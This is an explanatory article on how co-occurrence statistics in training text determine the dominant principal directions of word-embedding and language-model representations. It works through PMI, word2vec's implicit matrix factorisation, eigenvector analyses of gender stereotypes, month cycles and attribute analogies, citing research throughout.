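# How co-occurrence in training text shapes the dominant directions of language model representations

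## What are co-occurrence statistics and dominant directions?

A language model is a computer system that predicts text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to every word that might come next. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), "all" is likely after "so long and thanks for", and "wasn't" is unlikely. Large language models are neural networks that learn to make these predictions from enormous amounts of text. They represent text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers that can be pictured as points in a space with thousands of dimensions.

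The vectors a language model uses to represent text vary a great deal along a few directions and little along most others. One hypothesis is that these few directions come from the strongest statistical patterns in which words appear near one another in the training text. Some of the patterns in text are about people, such as which jobs are mentioned alongside men and which alongside women. If the hypothesis holds, some of the directions with the most variation could correspond to gender stereotypes.

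### Counting words that occur together

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most common English words are single tokens, while the German *Energieinhalt* ("energy content") breaks into three. Studies of word statistics usually use whole words as tokens and fix the vocabulary in advance. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) kept only the 25,000 most frequent words of English Wikipedia, which left 2.72 billion tokens.

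Two words co-occur if they appear within a set distance of each other, called the context window. With a window of two words, "nurse" in the sentence "The nurse said she was tired" co-occurs with "the", "said" and "she", but not with "was" or "tired". The sentence has nine co-occurring pairs, which make 18 ordered pairs when each is counted in both orders. One of the 18 has "nurse" first and "she" second, so the co-occurrence probability of "nurse" and "she" is 1/18. A word's unigram probability is the fraction of ordered pairs that start with it, which in a long text is close to the word's frequency. Here it is 3/18 for "nurse" and 4/18 for "she". If the two words appeared near each other only by chance, their co-occurrence probability would be the product of their unigram probabilities, 1/27. The actual probability is 1.5 times as large.

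That ratio is informative when computed over billions of words, rather than a single sentence, because it corrects for how often each word appears. The word "the" appears near almost everything, so a high raw count with "the" is not evidence of a special link. The logarithm of the ratio is the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of the two words. Simple word-embedding models learn from a table of numbers close to the PMI of each word pair.

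Real studies use wider windows and give nearby words more weight. Karkada and colleagues counted up to 16 words away on each side, with a weight that drops steadily from 16 for adjacent words to 1 at the edge. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used the same window on Wikipedia's nouns but set the weight to 16 divided by the distance, so a word two places away counts half as much as a neighbour. Karkada and colleagues found that such choices made little difference to their results. But because the window is limited, the counts don't directly capture associations that appear only across paragraphs, such as a character's sex on one page and her profession on the next.

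The distributional hypothesis, a theory from the 1950s, holds that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings, which is why we might expect co-occurrence counts to capture meaning. Jurafsky and Martin suggest that someone who did not know the word "difficult" could work out its meaning from seeing it beside "decision" and "steep hill", where "hard" also appears. The counts also capture unwanted patterns, because counting does not distinguish facts about meaning from facts about who held which job when people wrote the text. For example, a model trained on many sentences in which "he" follows "The professor said that" might come to associate professors only with men.

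### Embeddings, activations and unembeddings

Almost all current large language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A transformer has three kinds of vectors, and a claim that is true of one kind may not be true of another.

At the input, the model looks up each token's *embedding*, a vector that is the same in every sentence, in a table it learned during training. Each layer then computes an update, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention, and adds it to the token's vector. If **h**ᵢ is the vector that enters layer *i* and Fᵢ is that layer's computation, the vector that leaves is **h**ᵢ + Fᵢ(**h**ᵢ). *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes the whole network as a running sum to which every layer contributes. The vector at any point along the way is called an *activation*,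 and it depends on the context. At the output, the model multiplies the last activation by the *unembedding* of each token in its vocabulary to give every token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Some models use the same table for embeddings and unembeddings, while others learn two separate tables (*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, 2025).

Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, vectors of 2,304 numbers, and 26 layers. It has one embedding per token, but a different activation at every layer for each context in which the token occurs. In a simple word-embedding model, by contrast, the month "May" shares a single vector with the verb, so Karkada and colleagues had to leave the word out when they computed the main directions of the months. They did not have this problem with Gemma 2 2B, because their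 prompt, "The month of the year is May", made it clear that the word meant the month.

### Variance and principal components

The four points (3, 3), (−3, −3), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) form a stretched cloud that runs from bottom left to top right. The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 5 along both the horizontal and vertical axes, so these two values don't show the stretch. The variance is 9 along the rising diagonal and 1 along the falling diagonal, so the rising diagonal's share of the total variance is 90%.

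Principal component analysis (PCA) finds such directions in any number of dimensions. It first subtracts the mean from every vector. The first principal component is then the direction along which the vectors have the greatest variance, the second is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first, and so on. In algebraic terms, for *n* centred vectors **x**ᵢ, the components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix

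C = (1/n) Σᵢ **x**ᵢ**x**ᵢᵀ,

that is, the directions that C stretches without turning. The eigenvalue λₖ, the factor by which C stretches component *k*, equals the variance along it. Its variance share is λₖ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …). A dominant direction is one of the first few principal components of a stated set of vectors.

A few percent of the variance can be a large share for one direction. If vectors of 2,304 numbers varied equally in all directions, each direction would hold about 0.04% of the variance, so a direction with 5% holds more than a hundred times that share.

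PCA also doesn't label its components, so a person has to look at which words lie at either end of a component and decide what it stands for. Sometimes it stands for something uninteresting. When Karkada and colleagues analysed Gemma 2 2B's activations for the 48 contiguous US states, the largest component picked out states whose names take two tokens, such as New York and West Virginia. They dropped that component and plotted the ones after it, which followed geography.

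The dominant directions depend as much on which vectors are analyzed as on the method. Removing the two far points from the graph paper raises the falling diagonal's share of the variance from 10% to 100%, although the two remaining points have not moved. The choice of vectors has a similar effect in language models. In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) built 385 vectors from the activations of the model Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct, one for each pair of opposite traits such as warm and cold. Each vector was the difference between the model's average activation when it played characters at one pole and its average when it played characters at the other. The first principal component accounted for 37% of the variance among the 385 vectors and the second for 22%. These large shares describe only the variation among trait differences, because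 subtracting one pole from the other had already removed most of what the two sets of responses had in common, including much of their grammar and subject matter.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and obtained 377 to 463 role vectors per model. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 components explained 70% of the variance among those vectors. Together, the role components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in activations from 18,777 ordinary chatbot responses. The rest probably reflects the responses' content and syntax. The comparison is a little unfair to the role components, since a chatbot giving ordinary answers mostly stays in one role. Even so, a direction can explain much of the variance among four hundred role or trait vectors but little of the variance among a model's activations in general.

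### Four claims in one hypothesis

The idea that text statistics shape the dominant directions combines four claims:

1. Text statistics fix the main directions of simple word-embedding models.
2. Transformers inherit those directions.
3. More frequent patterns get larger directions.
4. Social patterns are among the patterns with large directions.

Simple embedding models learn only from the co-occurrence table, so it follows almost mathematically that their directions come from that table.

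A transformer learns from much more than co-occurrence counts, since it predicts each token from everything before it, so experiments are needed to tell whether it learns the same directions. Karkada and colleagues found that months, years and US states form much the same shapes in Gemma 2 2B as their theory derives from co-occurrence counts. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports that, early in training, a model performs just as well when its attention is replaced with the average over the corpus. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) studied how models learn to connect words with tokens that describe the surrounding scene. It found that co-occurrence counts accounted for transformers' early progress, but that later gains no longer tracked those counts. Transformers seem to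 learn word statistics first and then go beyond them. It is still unclear whether the directions they learn first remain the largest.

Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained networks on artificial data in which they controlled how common each property was. More common properties tended to take up more variance, but so did simpler properties and ones the network learned earlier, so a large direction does not prove that a pattern is frequent. Karkada and colleagues found that the months still formed a circle in the correct order after they reset the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the chance level. Other words also reflect the seasons, since "ski" often appears with December and "beach" with August. By this account, a direction grows large when many words share a pattern, and the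 count for any one pair hardly matters. Gender may therefore have a large direction, because it affects pronouns, names, family words and job titles, but the size of that direction would have to be measured.

The answer matters for social harm because stereotypes that lie along dominant directions could affect many outputs, including ones with no obvious connection to gender or race. They could also be hard to remove, since deleting a direction that carries much of the variation could damage whatever else depends on it.

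### Encoded, large and used

Much confusion in this field comes from treating three properties of a pattern as the same. A pattern is *encoded* if someone can read it off the vectors, for instance with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained for the purpose. It is *large* if it accounts for a big share of the variation in a stated set of vectors. It is *used* if the model's behaviour depends on it. Researchers test this by steering, which means adding or removing the direction and observing how the output changes.

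A network can compute a feature perfectly even when that feature accounts for little of the variance in its internal vectors. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows this in a four-layer network, much simpler than a language model, trained on strings of 32 binary inputs. The network had to output the value of one particular input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. It learned to do both tasks perfectly on new inputs. The researchers used a regression to predict the network's internal vectors from the correct answer to each task, and measured the share of variance that the prediction captured. In the layer just before the output, the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard one for about 5%. A plot of the first two principal components shows two clusters, sorted by the easy answer, with no visible trace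 of the hard one, so the plot alone would wrongly suggest that the network had not learned the hard task. Training the network on the hard task first narrowed the gap but did not close it.

A real language model can encode a property, such as personality, outside its directions of greatest variance. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) used regression to find a separate direction for each of the Big Five personality traits. The direction of greatest variance was much the same whichever trait the researchers examined, which suggests that it held no information about any of them. Geng and colleagues did find personality along the largest directions, probably because they analysed contrasts between opposite traits, which left little besides personality to vary.

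Geng and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not test whether their model uses the directions they found. Lu and colleagues ran such a test on the difference between a model's average activation in its default assistant role and its average across the other roles. This direction lies close to the first principal component of the role vectors. When they pushed the activations away from the assistant end, the models became more likely to take on other identities, and a stronger push often made them write in a mystical, theatrical style.

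## How do word counts become directions in a word-embedding model?

Word-embedding models give each word a single vector. They are so much simpler than transformers that researchers can calculate the main directions of their vectors from a table of word counts, without training a model.

### From counting to predicting

Researchers extracted directions from word counts long before neural language models became common. Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990), in *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, wanted a search for "car" to also find documents that only use the word "automobile". They made a table with a row for each term and a column for each document. They then applied singular value decomposition, which rewrites a table as a sum of simple patterns, from the largest to the smallest. Each pattern has one number per term and one per document, so keeping about 100 patterns gave every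 term a vector of about 100 numbers. Terms that appear in similar documents get similar vectors even if they never appear together.

Latent semantic analysis computes its directions by decomposing a table of counts, so the link between counts and directions is clear. The link is harder to see in word2vec, a program from 2013 that never builds a table. It reads through a text and adjusts its vectors a little at each step. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) describes a version in which every word has two vectors, one for when it is the centre word and one for when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of neighbours in the text, the program also draws *k* random words as fake neighbours. It then changes the vectors so that the dot product (the sum of the products of matching entries) rises for the real pair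 and falls for the fake ones.

Mikolov and colleagues made the program skip many occurrences of the most frequent words, because neighbours like "the" carry little information. With the formula in the original software, the program keeps about 16% of the occurrences of a word that makes up 5% of a text.

The resulting vectors became famous for completing analogies. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word other than those three is often "queen". Nobody had trained the program to do this, and for a while it was unclear what its vectors approximated.

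### The table behind word2vec

Levy and Goldberg (2014) showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* that word2vec approximates a table of PMI values. Suppose that a word and a neighbour occur together 300 times in the text, and that the random draws produce the same pair 100 times. The pair is then real in 300 of its 400 appearances in training, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 75%. Word2vec computes this probability from the dot product *x* as 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which equals 75% when *x* is log 3. The best dot product is therefore the logarithm of the ratio of real to random occurrences of the pair.

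In general, if #(w, c) is the number of times that word *w* occurs with neighbour *c*, and |D| is the number of pairs in the text, the random draws produce the pair about k·#(w)·#(c)/|D| times. The best dot product is therefore

**w**·**c** = log [#(w, c)·|D| / (#(w)·#(c))] − log k = PMI(w, c) − log k.

With one fake neighbour per real one, the dot products equal the PMI values, and with five, each dot product is lower than the PMI value by log 5, or about 1.6. Training is a factorization of the PMI table because it fits two small tables of vectors whose product reproduces a large table. The factorization is implicit because the program never builds the large table.

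The result holds exactly only if the vectors are long enough for every dot product to take its best value independently of the others. In practice they are far too short. Levy and Goldberg used vectors of at most 1,000 numbers for a vocabulary of 189,533 words, which gives a table of almost 36 billion entries. A model with vectors this short has to compress the table, and the directions it keeps depend on how it does so.

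Levy and Goldberg replaced all negative PMI values with zero, since PMI is minus infinity for a pair that never occurs, and used singular value decomposition to find the best approximation of the resulting table. The vectors worked slightly better than word2vec's for judging which words are similar. But on grammatical analogies, such as "good is to best as smart is to smartest", they reached at most 45% accuracy, against 63% for word2vec. Levy and Goldberg had identified the table but not the directions that remain after compression. They suspected that the difference in accuracy came from weighting, because word2vec's training penalizes errors on frequent pairs more heavily, while their decomposition treated every entry alike.

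### The eigenvectors of M*

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) found those directions for a slightly simplified version of word2vec in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. They simplified the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and solved the simplified problem exactly, instead of finding the ideal table and compressing it afterwards. The 2026 study of months and US states, also led by Karkada, builds on this result.

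The simplification replaces word2vec's logarithmic curves with parabolas that match them near zero. Write Pᵢⱼ for the co-occurrence probability of words *i* and *j*, and Pᵢ and Pⱼ for their unigram probabilities. With one fake pair per real pair, the contribution of the two words to the loss is proportional to

(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)·x²/4 − (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ)·x,

where *x* is the dot product of their vectors. The lowest point of this parabola is the corresponding entry of the normalized co-occurrence matrix:

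M*ᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ).

The top of the fraction is the amount by which the two words co-occur more than chance would predict. The bottom is the average of the actual and the chance probability. For words that co-occur about as often as chance predicts, M* is almost the same as PMI. The two only differ much at the extremes:

| Co-occurrence relative to chance | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
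| never | −∞ | −2 |
| one tenth | −2.30 | −1.64 |
| equal | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 times | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 times | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 100 times | 4.61 | 1.96 |

The parabola is steeper for frequent pairs, so errors on those pairs would still count for more. Karkada and colleagues cancelled this effect by giving each pair a weight of 1/(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ). They also gave each word one vector instead of two. If **W** is the table with one word vector per row, training then amounts to fitting **WW**ᵀ, the table of all dot products, to M* with the least squared error.

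A theorem from the 1930s solves this problem. Any symmetric table can be written as a sum over its eigenvectors,

M*ᵢⱼ = λ₁φ₁(i)φ₁(j) + λ₂φ₂(i)φ₂(j) + …,

where each eigenvector φₖ has one number for every word and the eigenvalue λₖ gives its size. If the word vectors have *d* numbers each, the best approximation keeps the *d* largest eigenvalues and drops the rest. The *k*-th coordinate of word *i* is

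Wᵢₖ = √λₖ · φₖ(i).

Because the squared entries of an eigenvector add up to 1, the squared *k*-th coordinates of all the words add up to λₖ. The eigenvalue λₖ therefore measures how much the word vectors spread along the *k*-th direction. Training can rotate all the vectors together, but a rotation doesn't change the distances between words or the share of variance along each dominant direction. In this model, the dominant directions of the word vectors are the top eigenvectors of a table of text statistics.

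### A stereotype in four words

A vocabulary of four words is enough to show how a stereotype can become a dominant direction. The values of M* below are invented:

| | he | she | engineer | nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **he** | 1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| **she** | 0.3 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **engineer** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| **nurse** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 |

All the pairs co-occur more than chance predicts, but "he" and "engineer" do so by 67%, and "he" and "nurse" by only 11%. The table has four eigenvectors, whose entries are all plus or minus one half:

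| Eigenvalue | he | she | engineer | nurse | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | + | + | + | + | nothing (shared by all four) |
| 1.1 | + | − | + | − | "he" and "engineer" from "she" and "nurse" |
| 0.7 | + | + | − | − | pronouns from jobs |
| 0.3 | + | − | − | + | "he" and "nurse" from "she" and "engineer" |

Readers can check an eigenvalue by multiplying each entry in a row of the first table by its sign and adding the results. For the stereotype, the row for "he" gives 1 − 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.1 = 1.1. Multiplying each entry of an eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue gives the word vectors. The vector for "he" is (0.69, 0.52, 0.42, 0.27), and the vector for "engineer" is (0.69, 0.52, −0.42, −0.27). Their dot product is 0.5, which matches the entry for the two words in the first table.

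Subtracting the mean removes the shared component, because all four words have the same value on it. The other three eigenvalues add up to 2.1, so the stereotype axis accounts for 52% of the remaining variance and is the first principal component of these four vectors.

If the text had no stereotype and every off-diagonal entry were 0.3, the shared eigenvalue would still be 1.9, but the other three would all be 0.7. Principal component analysis would then rank the stereotype axis no higher than any other axis that separates the words. In the first table, each pronoun's association with its matching job is 0.4 higher than with the other job. This gap raises the eigenvalue of the stereotype axis from 0.7 to 1.1 and lowers that of the opposite axis from 0.7 to 0.3. The eigenvalue for the difference between pronouns and jobs stays at 0.7 because each pronoun's average association with the two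 jobs is still 0.3.

Shorter vectors make the stereotype more prominent. If the model could store only two numbers per word, it would keep the shared component and the stereotype but lose the distinction between pronouns and jobs, so "he" and "engineer" would both have the vector (0.69, 0.52).

### The order in which a model learns its directions

The largest directions are also the ones that the model learns first. Karkada and colleagues showed that if the vectors start out very small, each component grows independently. It grows slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off when its spread reaches λₖ. The time it needs is about

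τₖ = (1/λₖ) · ln(λₖ/s²),

where s² is the component's spread at the start. The eigenvalue matters so much because early growth is exponential, at a rate equal to λₖ.

In the four-word example, with a starting value of 0.001, the shared component takes about 4 units of time, the stereotype 6.4, the difference between pronouns and jobs 9.4, and the last component 19. After 8 units, the stereotype has reached 86% of its final size and the pronoun–job difference only 28%. Stopping training early therefore has much the same effect as using short vectors, because both leave the model with only the largest components. A model may thus look more dominated by broad patterns early in training than it does later.

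### How well the theory matches word2vec

Two of the derivation's four assumptions change the algorithm itself, by replacing the logarithmic curves with parabolas and by weighting word pairs so that frequent ones don't count more. The other two, which Karkada and colleagues consider mere conveniences, are that the vectors start out very small and that training takes tiny steps, each based on the entire text. Their derivation for a random start has one step that still needs a rigorous proof, but their experiments used ordinary random batches of text and larger starting vectors, and the results agreed closely with the formula.

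The weights are the assumption that matters most. Changing one assumption at a time showed that the parabolas had almost no effect on how the components grew, whereas the weights made the components grow separately. In the original word2vec, the components mix a little during training, but the overall picture still holds, partly because skipping frequent words, as word2vec does, has roughly the same effect as the weights.

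The main test used 2 billion tokens of Wikipedia, a vocabulary of 10,000 words and vectors of 200 numbers. Word2vec answered 68.0% of a standard set of analogy questions correctly, and the simplified model 65.1%. Vectors calculated directly from M*, with no training, scored 66.3%. The same calculation with the PMI table scored 8.4%, or 50.6% with negative values set to zero. The two tables are nearly equal for most ordinary associations, but M* never falls below −2, while PMI falls towards minus infinity for pairs that rarely co-occur. PMI does worse because a least-squares method then mostly fits those pairs.

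The two models also have similar directions. In both, the first component is about biography, and the words closest to it are names such as "Jones", "Scott" and "Michael". The second component is about government ("council", "established", "republic") and the third is about geography ("adjacent", "located", "bay"). By the hundredth component, the closest words have no obvious theme. The dominant directions of these vectors are evidently the main topics of an encyclopedia, and a model trained on novels or chat logs would probably have different ones. Most of the first names near the biography component are men's, but a list of the words at one end of a component can't show whether the component separates men from women.

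Karkada and colleagues found that differences between related words, such as "went" minus "going", were usually spread over a handful of the top components. For verb tenses, many of these components related to history or change over time. Adding components first made the contrast clearer and then blurred it, because the later ones contributed more noise than signal. So a concept direction, found by comparing examples, can differ from every principal component and still consist mostly of the largest ones.

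The theory has limits even for word embeddings. A model with one vector per word cannot represent eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. This did not matter in the test, because 4,795 of the 10,000 eigenvalues were not negative and the model could represent only 200. But in a model with separate centre and neighbour vectors, large negative eigenvalues can also produce large directions. In their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues therefore rank the components by the absolute value of their eigenvalues. The 2025 paper did not test other embedding methods, such as GloVe.

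### What "frequent" means

The hypothesis that frequent patterns get large directions is ambiguous because "frequent" can mean at least four things: how common a word is, how common a pair of words is, how much more often a pair occurs than expected by chance, or how many words share a pattern.

M* largely removes the effect of word frequency. If a word became twice as common but kept the same mix of neighbours, its co-occurrence probabilities and the probabilities expected by chance would both double, so its entries in M* would hardly change. "He" could therefore appear far more often than "she" in a text without creating a direction that separates the two.

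A pair's frequency is also a poor guide to its value in M*. In the first 50 million words of a 2015 copy of Wikipedia, "Rico" follows "Puerto" 1,159 times and "and" follows "of" 1,190 times. But "Puerto Rico" occurs about 23,000 times as often as it would by chance, while "of and" occurs about one fortieth as often as it would by chance. M* is almost 2 for the first pair and −1.9 for the second. Pair frequency still has some influence in the original word2vec, which gives more weight to errors on common pairs.

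An entry of M* measures association relative to chance, but a strong association can rest on very little evidence. If two words each appear in 100 of a billion pairs, they would be expected to co-occur 0.00001 times by chance. A single co-occurrence is 100,000 times that number and pushes the entry almost to its maximum, while no co-occurrence puts it at its minimum. Karkada and colleagues limited the vocabulary to common words, which reduces the effect of such accidents.

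A direction's size depends on how strongly words associate above chance and how many words share the pattern. For example, suppose *n* words form two equal groups, and M* is +m for two words in the same group and −m for two words in different groups. The eigenvector's entries are positive for one group and negative for the other. Multiplying any word's row by these signs gives *n* terms of size *m*, all with the same sign, so the eigenvalue is *nm*.

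A pattern with a strength of 0.1 that covers 1,000 words therefore has an eigenvalue of 100, while one with a strength of 1.0 that covers 10 words has an eigenvalue of 10. Words from the same group co-occur only about 11% more often than chance in the weak pattern, too little for a reader to notice, and three times as often as chance in the strong one. The weak pattern's direction still has ten times the spread, and the model learns it first.

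The same rule holds in a more realistic model from the 2026 paper, where every word has a season and several yes-or-no attributes. Karkada and colleagues proved that each attribute's eigenvalue is the strength of its effect times the vocabulary size. The rule also explains why the months stayed in a circle even without any associations between them. Ten seasonal words were enough to put the months back in order, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" did not help. Similarly, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, discuss evidence that an analogy such as king–queen survives the removal of all the word pairs that make it up.

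For social patterns, the most blatant stereotypes may not have the largest directions. A very strong link between "she" and a dozen job titles could produce a smaller direction than slight gender associations in thousands of words for clothes, sports, emotions and family life. The ranking can also change with the choice of words. In the example with two patterns, each word moves by √m along the direction of its pattern, which is 0.32 for the weak pattern and 1 for the strong one. The weak pattern has the larger direction only because it includes so many words. In an analysis of just the ten words with the strong pattern, the strong pattern would have the larger direction.

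## What kinds of pattern produce which geometry?

The strength of a pattern and the number of words that share it determine how large its directions are. The kind of pattern determines how the words are arranged along those directions. Gender, in its simplest form, splits words into two groups, while the time of year runs in a cycle and biological categories branch like a tree. Researchers have worked out all three geometries in much the same way. They assume a simple rule for how often words co-occur, calculate the eigenvectors of the resulting table, and compare them with vectors computed from real text and with language model representations.

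### Yes-or-no attributes form parallelograms

Korchinski and colleagues treat a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not, and female or male. They assume that each attribute affects a word's neighbours independently of the others. In the simplest version, each attribute has a strength *s* between 0 and 1. Two words that match on the attribute co-occur 1 + *s* times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ on it co-occur 1 − *s* times as often.

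Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" match on royalty and differ on gender, so they co-occur 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times as often as they would by chance. "King" and "woman" differ on both, so they co-occur 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times as often as by chance.

Taking logarithms turns these products into sums. If aₖ(i) is +1 or −1 depending on whether word *i* has attribute *k*, then

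PMI(i, j) = constant + γ₁a₁(i)a₁(j) + γ₂a₂(i)a₂(j) + …, with γₖ = ½ log[(1 + sₖ)/(1 − sₖ)].

This is a sum over eigenvectors, like the one for M* in word2vec, and each attribute is an eigenvector of its own as long as the vocabulary contains every combination of attributes. A word's coordinate for attribute *k* is plus or minus √γₖ:

| | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| **man** | −0.83 | −0.45 |
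| **woman** | −0.83 | 0.45 |
| **king** | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| **queen** | 0.83 | 0.45 |

The four words are the corners of a rectangle, so "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands exactly on "queen".

*Analogies Explained* (2019) had already proved that analogies take this form in vectors built from PMI, with explicit terms for the error. Korchinski and colleagues add an account of which components an analogy depends on, and therefore how many dimensions the vectors need. In the example, vectors with room for only one attribute would represent royalty but not gender, so "king" and "queen" would be at the same point. Analogies that rely on a weak attribute work only once the vectors have enough dimensions to include its component.

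The logarithm also matters because a table of plain ratios has extra eigenvectors for combinations of attributes, which distort the rectangle. One such eigenvector puts "man" and "queen" on one side and "woman" and "king" on the other. The size of a combination's eigenvector depends on the product of the attributes' strengths, so a combination of two attributes with strengths of 0.8 (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) ranks above a single attribute with a strength of 0.5. Korchinski and colleagues compared vectors from the ratios with vectors from their logarithms on 19,544 analogy questions from 13 families, using the 10,000 words in their Wikipedia vocabulary. The vectors from the logarithms, with a small number added to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, answered more questions correctly.

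They also erased the associations between the paired words in each family, and accuracy barely fell. If an attribute such as gender affects thousands of words, erasing the link between "king" and "queen" changes only one entry out of thousands in each word's row, and the other entries still reflect the attribute.

Most words are neither male nor female, so Korchinski and colleagues also analyzed a version with a neutral value. The direction that separates the two poles keeps its eigenvalue, and a new, weaker direction separates neutral words from the rest. But they assumed that the three values are equally common, which is far from true of gender.

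### Cycles form circles, with the slowest waves on top

For months, which don't fall into two groups, Karkada and colleagues assume that co-occurrence depends only on how far apart two months are in the year. The entry in M* for January and February is then the same as the entry for November and December, and each row of the 12-by-12 table is the row above it shifted by one place.

The eigenvectors of such a table are waves. To see why, give month *j* the value cos(θj), where θ is 30°, so that the values go through one cycle a year. Multiplying the table by these values replaces each month's value with a weighted sum over all the months, in which a month at distance *d* has the weight C(d). The month *d* places later and the month *d* places earlier have the same weight, and their values add up to

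cos(θ(j + d)) + cos(θ(j − d)) = 2 cos(θd) · cos(θj).

The right-hand side is month *j*'s old value multiplied by 2 cos(θd), which is the same for every month. The table therefore stretches the wave without changing its shape, so the wave is an eigenvector. The argument works equally well for sine waves and for waves with more cycles a year. The eigenvalue of a wave with *k* cycles is

λ(k) = C(0) + 2C(1) cos(30°·k) + … + 2C(5) cos(150°·k) + C(6) cos(180°·k).

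A sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles have the same eigenvalue, so they take up two components of equal size. Plotting one against the other gives a circle.

To compare the sizes of the waves, suppose that C is 1 for a month with itself, 0.6 for neighbouring months, 0.3 at a distance of two months, 0.1 at three, and 0 beyond that:

| Cycles per year | Eigenvalue | Variance share (sine and cosine together) |
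|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 52% |
| 2 | 1.10 | 24% |
| 3 | 0.40 | 9% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.26 | 6% |
| 6 (one wave only) | 0.20 | 2% |

The slow waves are the largest because neighbouring months have the strongest associations. Neighbours have similar values on a slow wave, so their contributions add up, while on a fast wave they often have opposite signs and cancel. The months therefore form a circle when plotted on the two largest components, and adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle.

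Historical years lie on an open line. Their components are still waves, but with a fractional number of cycles. The largest component broadly follows the order of the years, and the next separates the middle of the period from its ends, so a plot of the two looks like an open loop. In Wikipedia the loop has kinks at the two world wars, because so many articles discuss those years that co-occurrence no longer depends only on distance in time. US states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada and colleagues could not derive a formula for their components and instead computed them numerically from distances on the map. The largest components again varied slowly from region to region.

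Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, measured how well the rule fits the months in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million tokens. The distance between two months in the year explained 87% of the variation in M* among pairs of months. The first four components of the month vectors matched the predicted waves with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the month names lowered the average to 0.35. Around the circle, the typical step from one month to the next was 31°, close to the ideal 30°.

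The same paper extends the argument to any pattern with a symmetry, a way of rearranging the words without changing their co-occurrences. In 371 chorales by Bach, for example, moving every chord up by the same interval hardly changes which chords appear near each other. The predicted positions of the 24 major and minor chords had a similarity of 0.98 to their vectors.

The evidence from language models is less precise. Karkada and colleagues compared their predictions with Gemma 2 2B for months, years and states, and with EmbeddingGemma, a model that turns sentences into single vectors, for states alone. The plots look alike, but the researchers judged the match only by eye. Some features of Gemma's geometry are unrelated to time. For instance, 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar activations because Gemma splits years into digits. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activations of seven large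 language models for stars and other objects in the night sky. In five of the models, the components appeared in the order expected for points on a sphere, from slow variation across the sky to fast. Vectors from four old astronomy books, with only 131,000 tokens in total, placed the objects roughly in their true positions, with a similarity of 0.55.

### Why the months stay in a circle without their own counts

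Karkada and colleagues also tested whether the circle depends on how often months appear near each other. In the M* table for their 25,000 Wikipedia words, they set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance, which turned all 144 month–month entries into zeros. They then computed vectors of 1,000 numbers from this table. The months still formed a circle in the correct order, with "May" left out as before, and the dot products of the month vectors came close to the erased entries.

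They edited the table without deleting any sentences. Deleting every sentence that mentions two months would also have changed the counts of other words. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos deleted sentences in this way in 2020, which provided the earlier evidence that analogies survive.

The missing information came from the rest of the vocabulary. In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, every seasonal word is associated with a particular time of year, and two words co-occur more often the closer their times are. The months are then 12 places on a ring that also holds many other words, such as "ski" and "beach". The table for the whole ring has the same wave-shaped eigenvectors as the table for the months.

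Erasing the 144 entries hardly disturbs those waves because the gaps between eigenvalues are large compared with the change it makes. An eigenvalue adds up contributions from all the words on the ring, so with ten times as many words, the eigenvalues and the gaps between them are ten times as large, while the number of erased entries stays at 144. No entry of M* is above 2 or below −2, so erasing them changes the product of the table and a vector of length 1 by at most 12 × 2 = 24. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about eigenvectors, the sine of the angle by which an eigenvector can turn is roughly at most the size of the change divided by the gap. With a gap of 240, the limit is about 6°. With ten times as many words, it is about 0.6°. The sine and cosine waves share an eigenvalue, so they can still mix with each other, but this only rotates the circle.

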